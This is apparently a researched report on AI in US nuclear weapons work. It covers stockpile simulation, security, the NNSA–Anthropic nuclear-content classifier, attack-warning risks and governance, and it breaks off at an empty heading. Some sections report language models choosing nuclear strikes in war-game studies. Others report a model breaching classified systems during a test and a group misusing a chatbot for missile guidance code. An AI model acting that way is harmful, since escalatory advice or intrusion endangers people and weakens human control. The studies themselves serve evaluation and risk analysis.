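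Very small explosions are hard to detect, especially in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. On 30 September 2026, NNSA detonated chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to recognise low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, linked the experiment to the kind of testing the United States suspects China of conducting.

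Inspectors could look for direct evidence, but the treaty's short-notice inspections can't be used until it enters into force. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries practised them in Namibia in November 2026, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). The Trump administration has also been pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026). Trump has given Chinese testing as his main reason for resuming US tests, and visits that included test sites could help settle whether China is testing.

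## Could this work raise tension between nuclear states?

Better simulation could raise tension by making a state doubt its own warheads or a rival's, by gathering weapons knowledge in one place where spies could steal it, or by speeding up the design of new warheads. It could also lead rivals to assume the worst about work they cannot see. The evidence is strongest for faster design, because NNSA openly pursues it. No public evidence links any of these effects to an actual crisis, and the same tools could reduce tension by making nuclear tests and spare warheads less necessary.

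### Doubt about whether warheads would work

A modest loss of reliability makes little difference to deterrence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state aims two warheads at one target, and each has a 95 per cent chance of working, whether or not the other works. Both fail in 0.25 per cent of cases (0.05 × 0.05), so at least one works in 99.75 per cent. If reliability falls to 90 per cent, at least one still works in 99 per cent of cases. A rival planning a surprise attack would gain almost nothing from the change, because if 50 warheads survived the attack, about 45 would work at 90 per cent reliability and about 40 at 80 per cent.

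A drop in warhead reliability may worry the stockpile's owner more than it worries a rival. A planner who wants a 99 per cent chance that at least one warhead works at each target needs two warheads per target if they are 90 per cent reliable, but three if they are 80 per cent reliable. For 100 targets, that means 100 more warheads, which a rival could mistake for preparation for war.

These sums assume that one warhead's failure makes another's no more likely. A fault shared by a whole type breaks that assumption. Suppose each type has a 5 per cent chance of a hidden fault that disables all its warheads, and that without the fault each warhead works 95 per cent of the time:

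| Two warheads aimed at one target | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| No shared faults, each 95 per cent reliable | 99.75% |
| No shared faults, each 90 per cent reliable | 99% |
| Same type, with a 5 per cent chance of a shared fault | 94.8% |
| Different types, each with a separate 5 per cent chance of a shared fault | 99.05% |

Adding more warheads of the same type cannot raise the chance above 95 per cent, but replacing one of the two with a different type recovers most of the loss. The United States has two types for each of its long-range missile forces partly for this reason. When NNSA considered a joint warhead for land-based and submarine missiles, Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists warned that one fault could then weaken both forces. The military might have to keep more of the other types in reserve, although one aim of the plan was to have fewer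 spares.

Different types of weapon can still share parts. Seapower reported that the faulty capacitors found in 2019 were meant for both a bomb and a submarine warhead, and that an expert panel advised NNSA to accept the delay and replace them. However, the Department of Defense says in its nuclear matters handbook that technicians can test versions of a warhead with common components as a family, which should make a common fault easier to find.

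Some faults have affected every weapon of a type. Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), in *Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture, and the Role of Nuclear Testing*, told Congress that a third of the designs deployed since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems. These problems affected many thousands of weapons. The three Livermore officials, who were arguing against tighter limits on testing, said that nuclear tests had identified three-quarters of the problems. Fetter (1992), in *Reasons for Nuclear Testing*, counted only one case in which a nuclear test had revealed a problem in a stockpiled weapon. The other tests had assessed problems that were already suspected. Two-thirds of the problems were design errors, which the laboratories had found and resolved within four years of first production. The counts may differ partly because Livermore included faults discovered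 in tests of other devices. Either way, the history suggests watching new designs closely in their first years.

One of these faults coincided with international tension. During the testing moratorium that began in 1958, scientists reanalysed old data and realised that an accident might set off a nuclear explosion in the new B28 bomb. Miller and colleagues report that the Air Force suspended missions in Europe and in effect grounded the bomb until the laboratories switched production to a safer design. They do not describe any Soviet reaction. The episode shows that a weakness can limit a force during a tense period, but it is not evidence that such a weakness leads to war.

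A rival might attack because of doubt about a stockpile only if it learned of the fault, believed that the fault disabled most of the surviving force, and expected the owner not to compensate in time. Even a real fault in one weapon type would rarely meet all three conditions for a force as varied as the American one. A small arsenal with one main type would be in more danger. Known imperfections are also routine, and deterrence has not collapsed because of them. According to GAO, NNSA's reports on each weapon type list its "exceptions and limitations".

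Simulation can change what leaders believe about their warheads without changing the warheads. Fetter distinguished reliability, how often weapons would work, from confidence, how often the people responsible think they would work. Deterrence depends mostly on confidence, so a false alarm from a model could do political damage even if every warhead were sound. Some supporters of a test ban welcomed lower confidence, arguing that nobody would start a war with weapons that might fail. Fetter thought this argument politically unwise, since few leaders would accept that they were better off doubting their own forces.

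### Theft of a trained model

A spy looking for evidence of a weakness has to find the right documents among millions. A language model trained on those documents would store much of their content in a single file that the spy could query. A hypothetical model with 100 billion weights of two bytes each would take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox.

If the knowledge is gathered in one place, a single theft could take all of it. Suppose three laboratories hold separate stores, each with a 5 per cent chance of a successful theft in a given decade. If the thefts are independent, the chance of losing at least one store is about 14 per cent, but the chance of losing all three is only about one in 8,000. If a single model holds everything and is equally well guarded, the chance of losing it all is 5 per cent. NNSA might guard one model better than three stores, but security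 would have to be far better to make a total loss as unlikely.

A stolen model would be a poor basis for starting a war. Its output might show a weakness that doesn't exist, and the thief would have no inspection records to check it against. Original documents would be more convincing. A rival would more likely use the model to improve its own warheads or to decide which documents to steal next, which would do harm more slowly.

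Public evidence about the threat comes from other systems. Former officials told Congress in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A thief may not need a model's file, because distillation trains a copy on the model's answers to a very large number of questions. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) reports that US intelligence and security agencies accused China of doing this to American models on a large scale. The weapons laboratories' air gaps make distillation much harder.

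Classified networks are not necessarily safe either. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said that an Anthropic model called Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours during a test (Associated Press, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). Warner attributed the claim to the head of the National Security Agency, and the agency declined to comment. It is not publicly known whether the test included the weapons laboratories' networks, and nobody has publicly reported the theft of a model trained on warhead data.

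The laboratories could limit the damage by training a separate model for each warhead type and recording every question staff ask. But separate models would be worse at spotting faults that two types share, and spotting those faults is one of the best reasons to combine the records.

### Weapons knowledge and public chatbots

A separate concern is that public chatbots could help a new country or group build a nuclear weapon. Fetter argued in 1992 that many countries could already design a simple one and that only a lack of weapons-grade material stopped them. If that is right, a chatbot that explains more physics removes a smaller obstacle than the lack of material.

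NNSA staff spent a year testing whether Anthropic's Claude models would give out dangerous nuclear knowledge. They then gave the company a list of warning signs, written so that people without clearances could use it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. The partners announced the classifier in August 2025 (Salem, 2025, *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool*).

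The companies and laboratories could not share real user conversations or classified examples, so they tested the classifier on hundreds of invented prompts. It caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 per cent correctly overall, so nearly three-quarters of the prompts must have been harmful. In real use almost all are harmless, so false alarms matter far more. If 10 conversations in a million are harmful and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, it would catch nine or ten real cases and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

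Anthropic saw false alarms after it deployed the classifier. Events in the Middle East led many users to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of their conversations. A second program, which reviewed flagged conversations together, recognised these as discussions of the news. The classifier also caught test questions from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running.

An AI filter for nuclear content does not cover everything a nuclear force needs. *Using AI for Weapons Development* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an Anthropic report that a group in northern Yemen had used Claude to write guidance software for missiles, including one with a planned range above 2,000 kilometres. These were not nuclear weapons, but delivery systems are a large part of any nuclear programme.

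### Faster warhead design

Engineers use the same simulation codes to maintain old warheads and to design new ones. In its AI strategy, NNSA assigns one computing programme to develop tools to "design, certify, and qualify" the stockpile. David Beck, now head of NNSA's weapons programmes, told senators in 2025 that AI could give the United States "a continued advantage" in designing and manufacturing nuclear weapons (The Washington Times, 2025). In written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, he also promised to emphasise stockpile stewardship.

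NNSA administrator Williams (2026) said in a May speech, *Remarks at SW21*, that "the era of primarily emphasizing Stockpile Stewardship is over". He called AI central to the agency's future and said the agency would spend $600 million on AI this year. A new team is meant to cut the time to field a weapon from ten years or more to five, and to provide two new nuclear capabilities by 2028.

In September, Williams answered the charge that this would start an arms race. He wrote that the United States is in a "capabilities race" with Russia and China, centred on science and manufacturing, rather than an arms race. He argued that rivals have less reason to create a new threat if the United States can quickly build a weapon to meet it.

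The argument is somewhat persuasive. Suppose a rival needs eight years to field a new weapon after the United States detects the work. If the American response takes 13 years, as the B61-12 bomb took to reach first production, the rival has a five-year advantage. If the response takes five years, the rival gets no advantage and might decide not to build the weapon. *Trump’s New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control*, from CSIS, a Washington research institute, likewise argues that the United States may need a larger and more varied arsenal to manage regional conflicts, and should also pursue arms control.

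But a rival would have to believe that the United States would use its speed only to respond. Williams told his May audience that NNSA might also develop new systems "in anticipation" of new requirements, and wanted to deliver weapons "at a pace that our enemies cannot hope to match". A Russian or Chinese planner could reasonably conclude that waiting was dangerous. If both sides could field weapons in five years instead of ten, they could respond to each other's new weapons twice as often.

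The Union of Concerned Scientists expects the warheads that will contain the new pits to "only fuel further international instability". Spaulding and Asplund add that the United States does not need new warheads to maintain its land-based missile force unless it plans to put more warheads on each missile. They object to the weapons and the pace of production, whether or not AI helps design them.

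Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors the Livermore laboratory, is more concerned with AI itself, and warns that it could speed up warhead modernisation while public oversight remains as slow as before. Outsiders cannot examine a model trained on classified data the way they can read an environmental report or a safety analysis. The group's examples mostly concern accidents, pollution and worker safety. They bear on escalation only indirectly, in that Congress and the public would have less time to object to a new weapon before NNSA built it.

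How much AI speeds up weapons work is uncertain. The savings claimed for the Aires Tide test vehicle are hard to check, and building a finished design still takes plutonium, explosives and factory space. Williams's best example of speed, the B61-13 bomb, had little to do with AI. It reached first production almost a year early, he said, because managers had told staff to accept more risk to the programme.

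The longer-term effect on arms control may matter more. When Fetter wrote in 1992, designing a new warhead took at least half a dozen nuclear tests, and nearly everyone agreed that a test ban would prevent new types. The United States now expects to certify a new warhead, the W87-1, without nuclear testing. As simulation improves, a test ban restrains designers less, at least in countries with good simulation codes and plenty of data from past tests.

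China's stockpile has more than doubled since 2019, and the Pentagon expects it to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, uses Chinese sources to argue that the country's leaders have based the size of their force since the 1960s on whom they saw as the main adversary. If so, a faster American programme could encourage further growth. But China's expansion was well under way before NNSA's current AI push, so AI-assisted warhead design cannot have started it.

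### What rivals cannot see

Other states can learn something about a weapon from a nuclear test, which is hard to hide, but not from a simulation. Even if they see a new supercomputer or a larger budget, they cannot tell whether the computer is estimating the life of a rubber seal or the yield of a new warhead. FedScoop (2026) reported that Williams told an audience in June that his role in the Genesis Mission was "to run the dark side of that", which did not make the distinction clearer.

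Secrecy would cause escalation only if a rival assumed the hidden work was threatening and responded by building more weapons or putting its forces on higher alert. Chinese military researchers worry about American AI. *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a New York Times review of more than 100 of their studies. Their fear that AI could find missiles is only indirect evidence of how they would judge stockpile work, which uses AI to simulate warheads.

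Americans see equally little of Chinese work. In 2018 Stephen Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that China's main weapons institute had carried out about 200 laboratory experiments simulating the physics of a nuclear blast between September 2014 and December 2017. That is about five a month, compared with fewer than one a month in the United States. These counts do not show how large the experiments were or whether they served old warheads or new ones. China now has some of the most modern nuclear research facilities in the world, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). A survey of military AI by the Swedish institute SIPRI (2026) lists Chinese simulation and modelling in satellites, but this provides little information about warheads.

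Less is public about Russia. Its weapons laboratory at Sarov sells simulation software called Logos to Russian industry and has been building a giant laser for fusion research. Neither project shows how Russian scientists assess their stockpile or how much they use machine learning to do it.

Contact between scientists could remove some of the guesswork. The James Martin Center recounts how American weapons laboratories began working with Chinese counterparts on nuclear security after the two countries resumed relations in the 1970s. Simulation could also help inspectors. The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* (2025) reported that Chinese researchers simulated millions of components, some with weapons-grade uranium and others with substitutes, and trained a neural network to tell them apart. The aim is to let an inspector confirm that a warhead is real without learning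 its design. Both sides would first have to trust the network, and each might suspect the other of tampering with it.

### How better simulation could reduce tension

The best-supported benefit of simulation is that it reduces the need for nuclear tests, since the United States has not conducted one for more than three decades. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) treated confidence in the stockpile as the main American concern about a permanent ban, and judged that the United States could maintain its warheads without test explosions if it paid for the necessary work.

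Early warning of faults could also reduce the number of spare warheads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 warheads of one type are deployed and a factory can make 80 replacements a year. The spares needed to cover the loss of the whole type are:

spares = 400 − 80 × years of warning

The military needs 320 spare warheads if it has one year's warning of a weakness in the stockpile, 160 if it has three years' warning, and none if it has five. A smaller reserve would give a rival less to fear, because fewer warheads could be loaded onto missiles in a crisis.

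The policy is contentious because warning of a fault is useful only if a factory can act on it, and a factory that can replace old warheads can also make additional ones. Kristensen told The Washington Times (2022) that the plan for shrinking the reserve of warheads kept against technical faults was "to increase production capacity". Part of the reserve also exists so that the United States can deploy more warheads if relations worsen, and better forecasts of ageing would not change that.

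JASON wants forecasts of pit life to inform the production schedule. These forecasts could also let NNSA avoid rushing an unfamiliar part into service, but NNSA might not choose to slow down. In his speech announcing the turn to production, Williams called stewardship a "tremendous success" and treated that success as a foundation for building new weapons sooner.

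## What are the dangers of AI in nuclear warning, planning and command?

Error rates that are tolerable in stockpile assessment could be far too high in nuclear command and control, because there is less time to catch mistakes. A second laboratory has months to find an error in a computer's assessment of a warhead, but people may have only minutes to recognize that a computer's report of an incoming attack is false. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to travel between continents, and one fired from a nearby submarine can arrive sooner.

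### Where AI could enter

In every state whose procedures are known, a national leader orders nuclear use and a chain of people passes the order to the launch crews. Herbert Lin writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that nobody has seriously proposed giving that decision to a computer, but AI could still influence it. Software could combine satellite and radar readings to judge whether an attack is under way. Planners could use AI in peacetime to work out the best route for a cruise missile, and a language model could draw up options for commanders during a crisis. According to Lin, it was not publicly known in 2025 how any particular state used AI for these tasks. The case for concern therefore rests on past incidents, known software failings and experiments.

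Peacetime planning is the least dangerous of these uses. Staff can spend weeks checking a missile route proposed by an AI program, and they can measure whether it is shorter or safer than another. If the same program chose targets during a war, nobody would have time to check its choices. Advice about what an adversary intends is risky even when there is time to check it, because staff have no known answer to compare it with.

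### False alarms and the 1979 training tape

No state has launched a nuclear missile attack, so developers have to train and test warning software on simulated ones, which may not resemble a real attack. The rarity of attacks also makes an alarm hard to interpret. In an invented example, a system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, as it might be in peacetime, an alarm is about 99 per cent likely to be false. If a grave crisis raises that chance to one in 1,000, the same alarm is about 91 per cent likely to be real. A false alarm is therefore most dangerous in a crisis, when leaders have good reason to believe it. Leaders cannot tell from the sensors which of the two chances applies, because that depends on the adversary's intentions.

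In November 1979, someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into a working computer of the US nuclear command system and set off a false alarm. Lin argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have judged the attack to be real. A realistic tape contains the readings that a real attack would produce, so somebody could discover the mistake only by looking outside the data, for instance by asking whether anyone was running an exercise.

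The argument is convincing for an AI system that gets its data through the affected computer. A system with its own connection to each radar and satellite might have detected that the sensors themselves were reporting nothing. How well AI would handle such an error depends at least as much on its data sources as on its reasoning.

Combining sensor data in one program can also remove a safeguard. Suppose two independent sensors each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Both will do so on the same day only once in a million days. If both feed a program that wrongly reports that they have each detected an attack on one day in 10,000, such false alarms become about 100 times as frequent. Officers who see only the program's conclusion cannot tell whether the sensors agree or the program has made a mistake.

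### Undue trust and lack of time

People tend to defer too much to a computer's conclusions, a habit known as automation bias. Lin describes a hypothetical chain in which AI does everything from processing sensor data to giving the leader a confident recommendation. The leader still makes the decision, but has only the information the system supplies and so has no good way to judge whether the recommendation is right.

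Automation bias can cancel out the benefit of a more accurate warning system. In a hypothetical case, an old system raises ten false alarms over several decades. Duty officers know the system's faults and dismiss nine of the alarms, so one reaches the country's leader. A new AI system raises only two false alarms over the same period, but the officers have come to trust it and dismiss only one. One false alarm still reaches the leader, and it now comes from a system that is almost never wrong. Exercises with planted false alarms could show whether officers are still checking the system's warnings.

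The pressure to decide quickly depends largely on which weapons a state has. If an attack could destroy its missiles in their silos, its leaders may feel they have to launch on warning, before the incoming warheads arrive. Lin points out that a state without silo-based missiles would not face that choice, so the same warning software is more dangerous in some countries than others. A state that relies on hidden submarines can wait to see whether an alarm is real.

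### Submarines and satellites

Submarines give leaders time only while they stay hidden. Lin warns that a rival might combine AI with advanced sensors to find them, and might then be more tempted to try a disarming first strike.

Detection would have to be very good for such an attack to make sense. Imagine that a state has four submarines at sea and that a rival has a 50 per cent chance of locating each one at a given moment. If the chances are independent, the rival will know where all four are only about 6 per cent of the time. If its chance of locating each one rises to 90 per cent, that figure rises to about 66 per cent. Even then, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one submarine survives, and it may carry dozens of warheads. But the state does not know how well its rival can detect the submarines. If it overestimates the rival's ability, it may put other forces on higher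 alert well before the danger is real.

Lin's third scenario begins in a conventional war. One side authorises an AI system to attack satellites that help its enemy aim conventional weapons. If those satellites also serve the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy could see their loss as preparation for a nuclear strike. Lin thinks nuclear war is much more likely to grow out of a conventional war than to start without one, which makes this scenario especially important. A promise of human control over nuclear launch would not prevent it, because the AI system has no connection to nuclear weapons.

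### War games played by language models

No public experiments have tested AI in real warning systems, but several have tested how language models behave as leaders or advisers in a simulated crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five early models each run eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. The nations could choose from 27 kinds of action, from peace negotiations to nuclear attack. Each model played ten games in each of three scenarios, one of which began without any conflict.

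GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. In the scenario without an initial conflict, about 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear. The eight nations took several hundred actions in each game, so this averaged 1.2 nuclear actions per game. GPT-4-Base, a version without the usual safety training, chose nuclear actions about 7 per cent of the time. One explanation it gave was, "We have it! Let's use it." Escalation was often sudden and followed no pattern the researchers could predict.

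Rivera and colleagues called their results a proof of concept. They gave the nations conflicting goals and did not thoroughly test how the models would behave without those goals.

A small change in a model's instructions can greatly reduce escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated part of the experiment with a small model from the French company Mistral, adding fewer than 50 words that asked the model to think privately about ways to de-escalate before it acted. The average escalation score, which weights each action by its severity, fell by 57 per cent. The share of games with nuclear actions fell from about six in ten to zero. Making the model's output less random also reduced escalation, by 48 per cent.

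Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature, but they tested only one model and did not measure whether the calmer nations still achieved their other aims. The result is also only partly reassuring, because if 50 words can make a model much more cautious, a different 50 might make it much more aggressive.

### The figure of 95 per cent

The widely reported finding that AI models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a February 2026 study from King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then chose their actual move from 30 options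 ranging from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities.

In 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent), at least one side reached or exceeded the level that Payne called "limited nuclear use", a tactical strike on a military target. In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

The count of nuclear use could include threats and accidents as well as deliberate strikes. Two of the options above that level are worded as threats against cities. Payne mentions three such threats that had not been backed up by nuclear use, but does not say whether any game was counted because of a threat alone. If all three were in separate games without a nuclear strike, nuclear weapons would actually have been used in 17 of the 21 games, or 81 per cent. The simulation also included accidents. Whenever a player chose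 a nuclear-level option, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace it with one up to three levels higher, which could turn a threat into a strike.

The rules also rewarded escalation:

- The side that chose the more severe action gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game.
- A threat against cities had much less effect on territory until one side had used a tactical nuclear weapon, so using one made later threats more valuable.
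- The published rules deducted nothing for civilian deaths.
- The scenarios described backing down as disastrous. One told each leader that whoever struck first would "likely survive and dominate".

The models never chose any of the eight options that involved concessions. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming", but it is less surprising in a game where the milder action usually loses ground.

The rules do not fully explain the results, because the three models behaved differently under the same rules. GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Near the final turn of one game, its stated reasoning was that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the time limit may not be the whole cause.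 This result is still the most relevant to nuclear warning, because a leader who has received a warning always faces a deadline.

All-out nuclear war broke out three times, always in games with a deadline. Twice, an accident raised GPT-5.2's chosen action to that level. The third time, Gemini deliberately chose all-out war on the fourth turn of the scenario that urged a first strike.

The models also misjudged each other, which would matter if they were used as advisers. In one game, Gemini noted that its opponent's repeated empty threats might conceal a real strike, but it still predicted only another threat. The opponent, GPT-5.2, then made a far more extreme choice, which an accident turned into all-out war. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, which ranged from threats to strikes.

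### Later tests of the same models

Two larger experiments in August 2026 show how strongly such results depend on the test, though neither repeated Payne's game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 nuclear policy scenarios written by two specialists in international relations. Half of the scenarios were about escalation. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and whether the text stressed a threat to that country's survival. They asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

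In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, from 8 to 22 per cent of the time depending on the model. On average, the eight models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that the difference is not necessarily bias, since some countries do threaten to use nuclear weapons early.

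The answers were also unstable. The models gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model sometimes chose a nuclear option and sometimes a non-nuclear one. A commander who consulted such a system once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. Greater consistency did not always mean greater restraint, as Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

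*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on a single decision. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against an opponent with no nuclear weapons and no way to retaliate. The prompt told the model to win and did not mention civilians or ethics. Launching always guaranteed victory, but sometimes the model's side was already certain to win without it.

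Five of the nine models launched in nearly every condition. For others, the decision depended heavily on the language of the prompt. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Touchent then kept the prompt in English but told the model which language to reason in. Telling it to write out its analysis in English raised the launch rate from 40 per cent to 93. When it reasoned in Japanese, it launched in 37 per cent of runs and more often mentioned the human cost. An agency could easily add an instruction about which language to use without expecting it to affect the advice.

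GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments, with very different results:

| Experiment | Situation | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | A crisis of up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | A crisis that ends after 12 to 20 turns | 100% of games |
| Touchent | One move against an opponent that cannot retaliate | 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | One choice among five options in a realistic crisis | Under 2% of answers |

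A game with many turns offers more chances to use a nuclear weapon than a single question does, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Even so, they vary too widely to support any general statement about how often GPT-5.2 would recommend a nuclear strike. To find out how its own system would behave, a military would have to test it with the instructions, documents and time limits it would have in use.

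### How people compare

None of these three experiments included human players, so nobody knows how often national security experts would have used nuclear weapons under Payne's rules. The closest comparison is an older game that had no nuclear options. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 experts in 48 teams played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams of players in the same crisis.

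Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose ten and GPT-4o chose nine. Overall, the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts'. The President's instructions were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. Adding these instructions made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels.

The models were also poor at imitating disagreement. Their simulated discussions had what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony", and their decisions hardly changed even when the prompt described the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. Real advisers are useful partly because one of them may object. Newer models may be better at imitating disagreement, but the later experiments did not test this.

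Payne suggests that the models used nuclear weapons readily because they lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. That is possible, but Touchent's results suggest that the wording of the task also matters a great deal. Payne's other explanation is that people might be less restrained than the historical record implies, since nobody has seen how leaders would act under even greater pressure. Running the game with human players would help to separate these explanations.

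### How AI could reduce the danger

AI could help leaders most by giving them more time. Suppose an incoming missile will land in 30 minutes. Analysts need 10 minutes to resolve conflicting signals, and sending out orders takes 8, which leaves 12 for a decision. If AI cut the analysis to 4 minutes, the leader would have 18 minutes to decide. The leader could use the extra time to contact the other government or wait for another radar to confirm the warning. The gain would disappear if the AI were wrong more often than the analysts, or if commanders used the saved time to launch sooner.

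One cautious approach would be to use AI to flag possible false alarms but never to raise an alarm. It might detect, for example, that the supposed missiles match a stored training exercise. The main risk would then be that it wrongly dismissed a real attack. A state whose submarines would survive the attack could accept that risk more easily than one that depended on missiles in silos.

AI could also improve the security of nuclear weapons. The US military continually checks everyone who works with them for signs such as financial trouble, substance misuse or security violations. Lin suggests that AI could search the large amount of information involved and flag cases for a person to review. It could also help confirm the identity of people entering a secure area, for instance from the way they walk. Mistakes in these tasks are usually easier to correct than mistakes about whether an attack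 is under way, because people have time to investigate.

### Is a human in the loop enough?

Many safety proposals depend on keeping a "human in the loop", meaning that a person makes the final decision. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) argues that this may be "necessary but insufficient", because new technology could make the information on which people base their decisions less reliable. The report, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, draws on interviews with 32 experts in nuclear security and technology.

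An adversary might achieve this without breaking into any nuclear system. AI can search the data left by phones and other devices for patterns that could reveal who works with nuclear weapons and how they spend their days. The adversary could then send these people deceptive or threatening messages by personal email, text or phone. Only the recipients would see them, so commanders might not realise that their staff were being targeted. Shaw and colleagues also warn that adversaries could corrupt the data that language models learn from.

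Similar technology can threaten nuclear forces physically. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked five Russian air bases with drones launched from civilian trucks parked nearby, and reportedly hit bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. A leader who learned of such an attack would have to judge quickly whether it was part of a conventional war or the start of an attempt to destroy the country's nuclear forces.

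The interviews are expert opinion, and Shaw and colleagues say that their report does not represent a consensus. They also list greater confidence in warnings among the possible benefits of new technology. But the 1979 false alarm supports their main point. People were in the loop throughout, which helped only because they could find out that the attack on their screens was not real. If AI had produced the warning, checked it and advised on the response, a person making the final decision would have been much less likely to discover the mistake.

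## Which rules apply, and do they cover stockpile simulation?

Almost none of the rules on AI and nuclear weapons apply to stockpile simulation. Governments have promised to keep people in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and some of those promises may also cover warning and planning. One US law mentions stockpile stewardship, but mainly to encourage the use of AI in that work.

### Promises of human control

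In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a person "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States used nearly the same words in a joint paper that year. Britain also promised, in its 2022 strategy for military AI, that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". The only one of these promises that rivals made together came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

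The Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" in the American and joint statements could extend to attack warnings, which inform the president's decision, and perhaps to the options that planners prepare. Herbert Lin points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that it is unclear whether "the loop" includes these steps. He prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control", which at least make officials ask what the person is supposed to do.

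"Informing" might also cover warhead assessment, since doubts about one type of warhead could affect which weapons a president chose. But that reading would change little, because the laboratory directors already make the yearly assessment themselves.

All of these promises are policy, so a later government can drop them. The Trump administration chose not to do a full posture review, in which it could have renewed or changed the American promise.

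### The United Nations resolution

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command and control, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution demanded that people keep control and oversight of these systems and urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies explaining how they would do so. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations.

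None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, from the Singapore research institute RSIS, notes that the resolution is not legally binding and describes the states' reasons. Russia wanted the nuclear-armed states to discuss the subject among themselves first. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out the possible benefits of AI for command and control. These three are unlikely to have objected to human control itself, because they had already promised it.

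Pakistan, which abstained, complained that the resolution did not cover risks outside command and control. Stockpile simulation is outside command and control, but the preamble is broad enough to include it, since the Assembly noted there that AI applications "related to nuclear weapons" should help to reduce risk in support of disarmament. A preamble creates no duties, but NNSA's plan to use AI to build new warheads faster would be hard to reconcile with that aim.

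The Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for 2026, but the United States is unlikely to accept a UN rule on the computers in its weapons laboratories. It also voted against a broader resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's warning about a "global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology".

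### US law on AI and the stockpile

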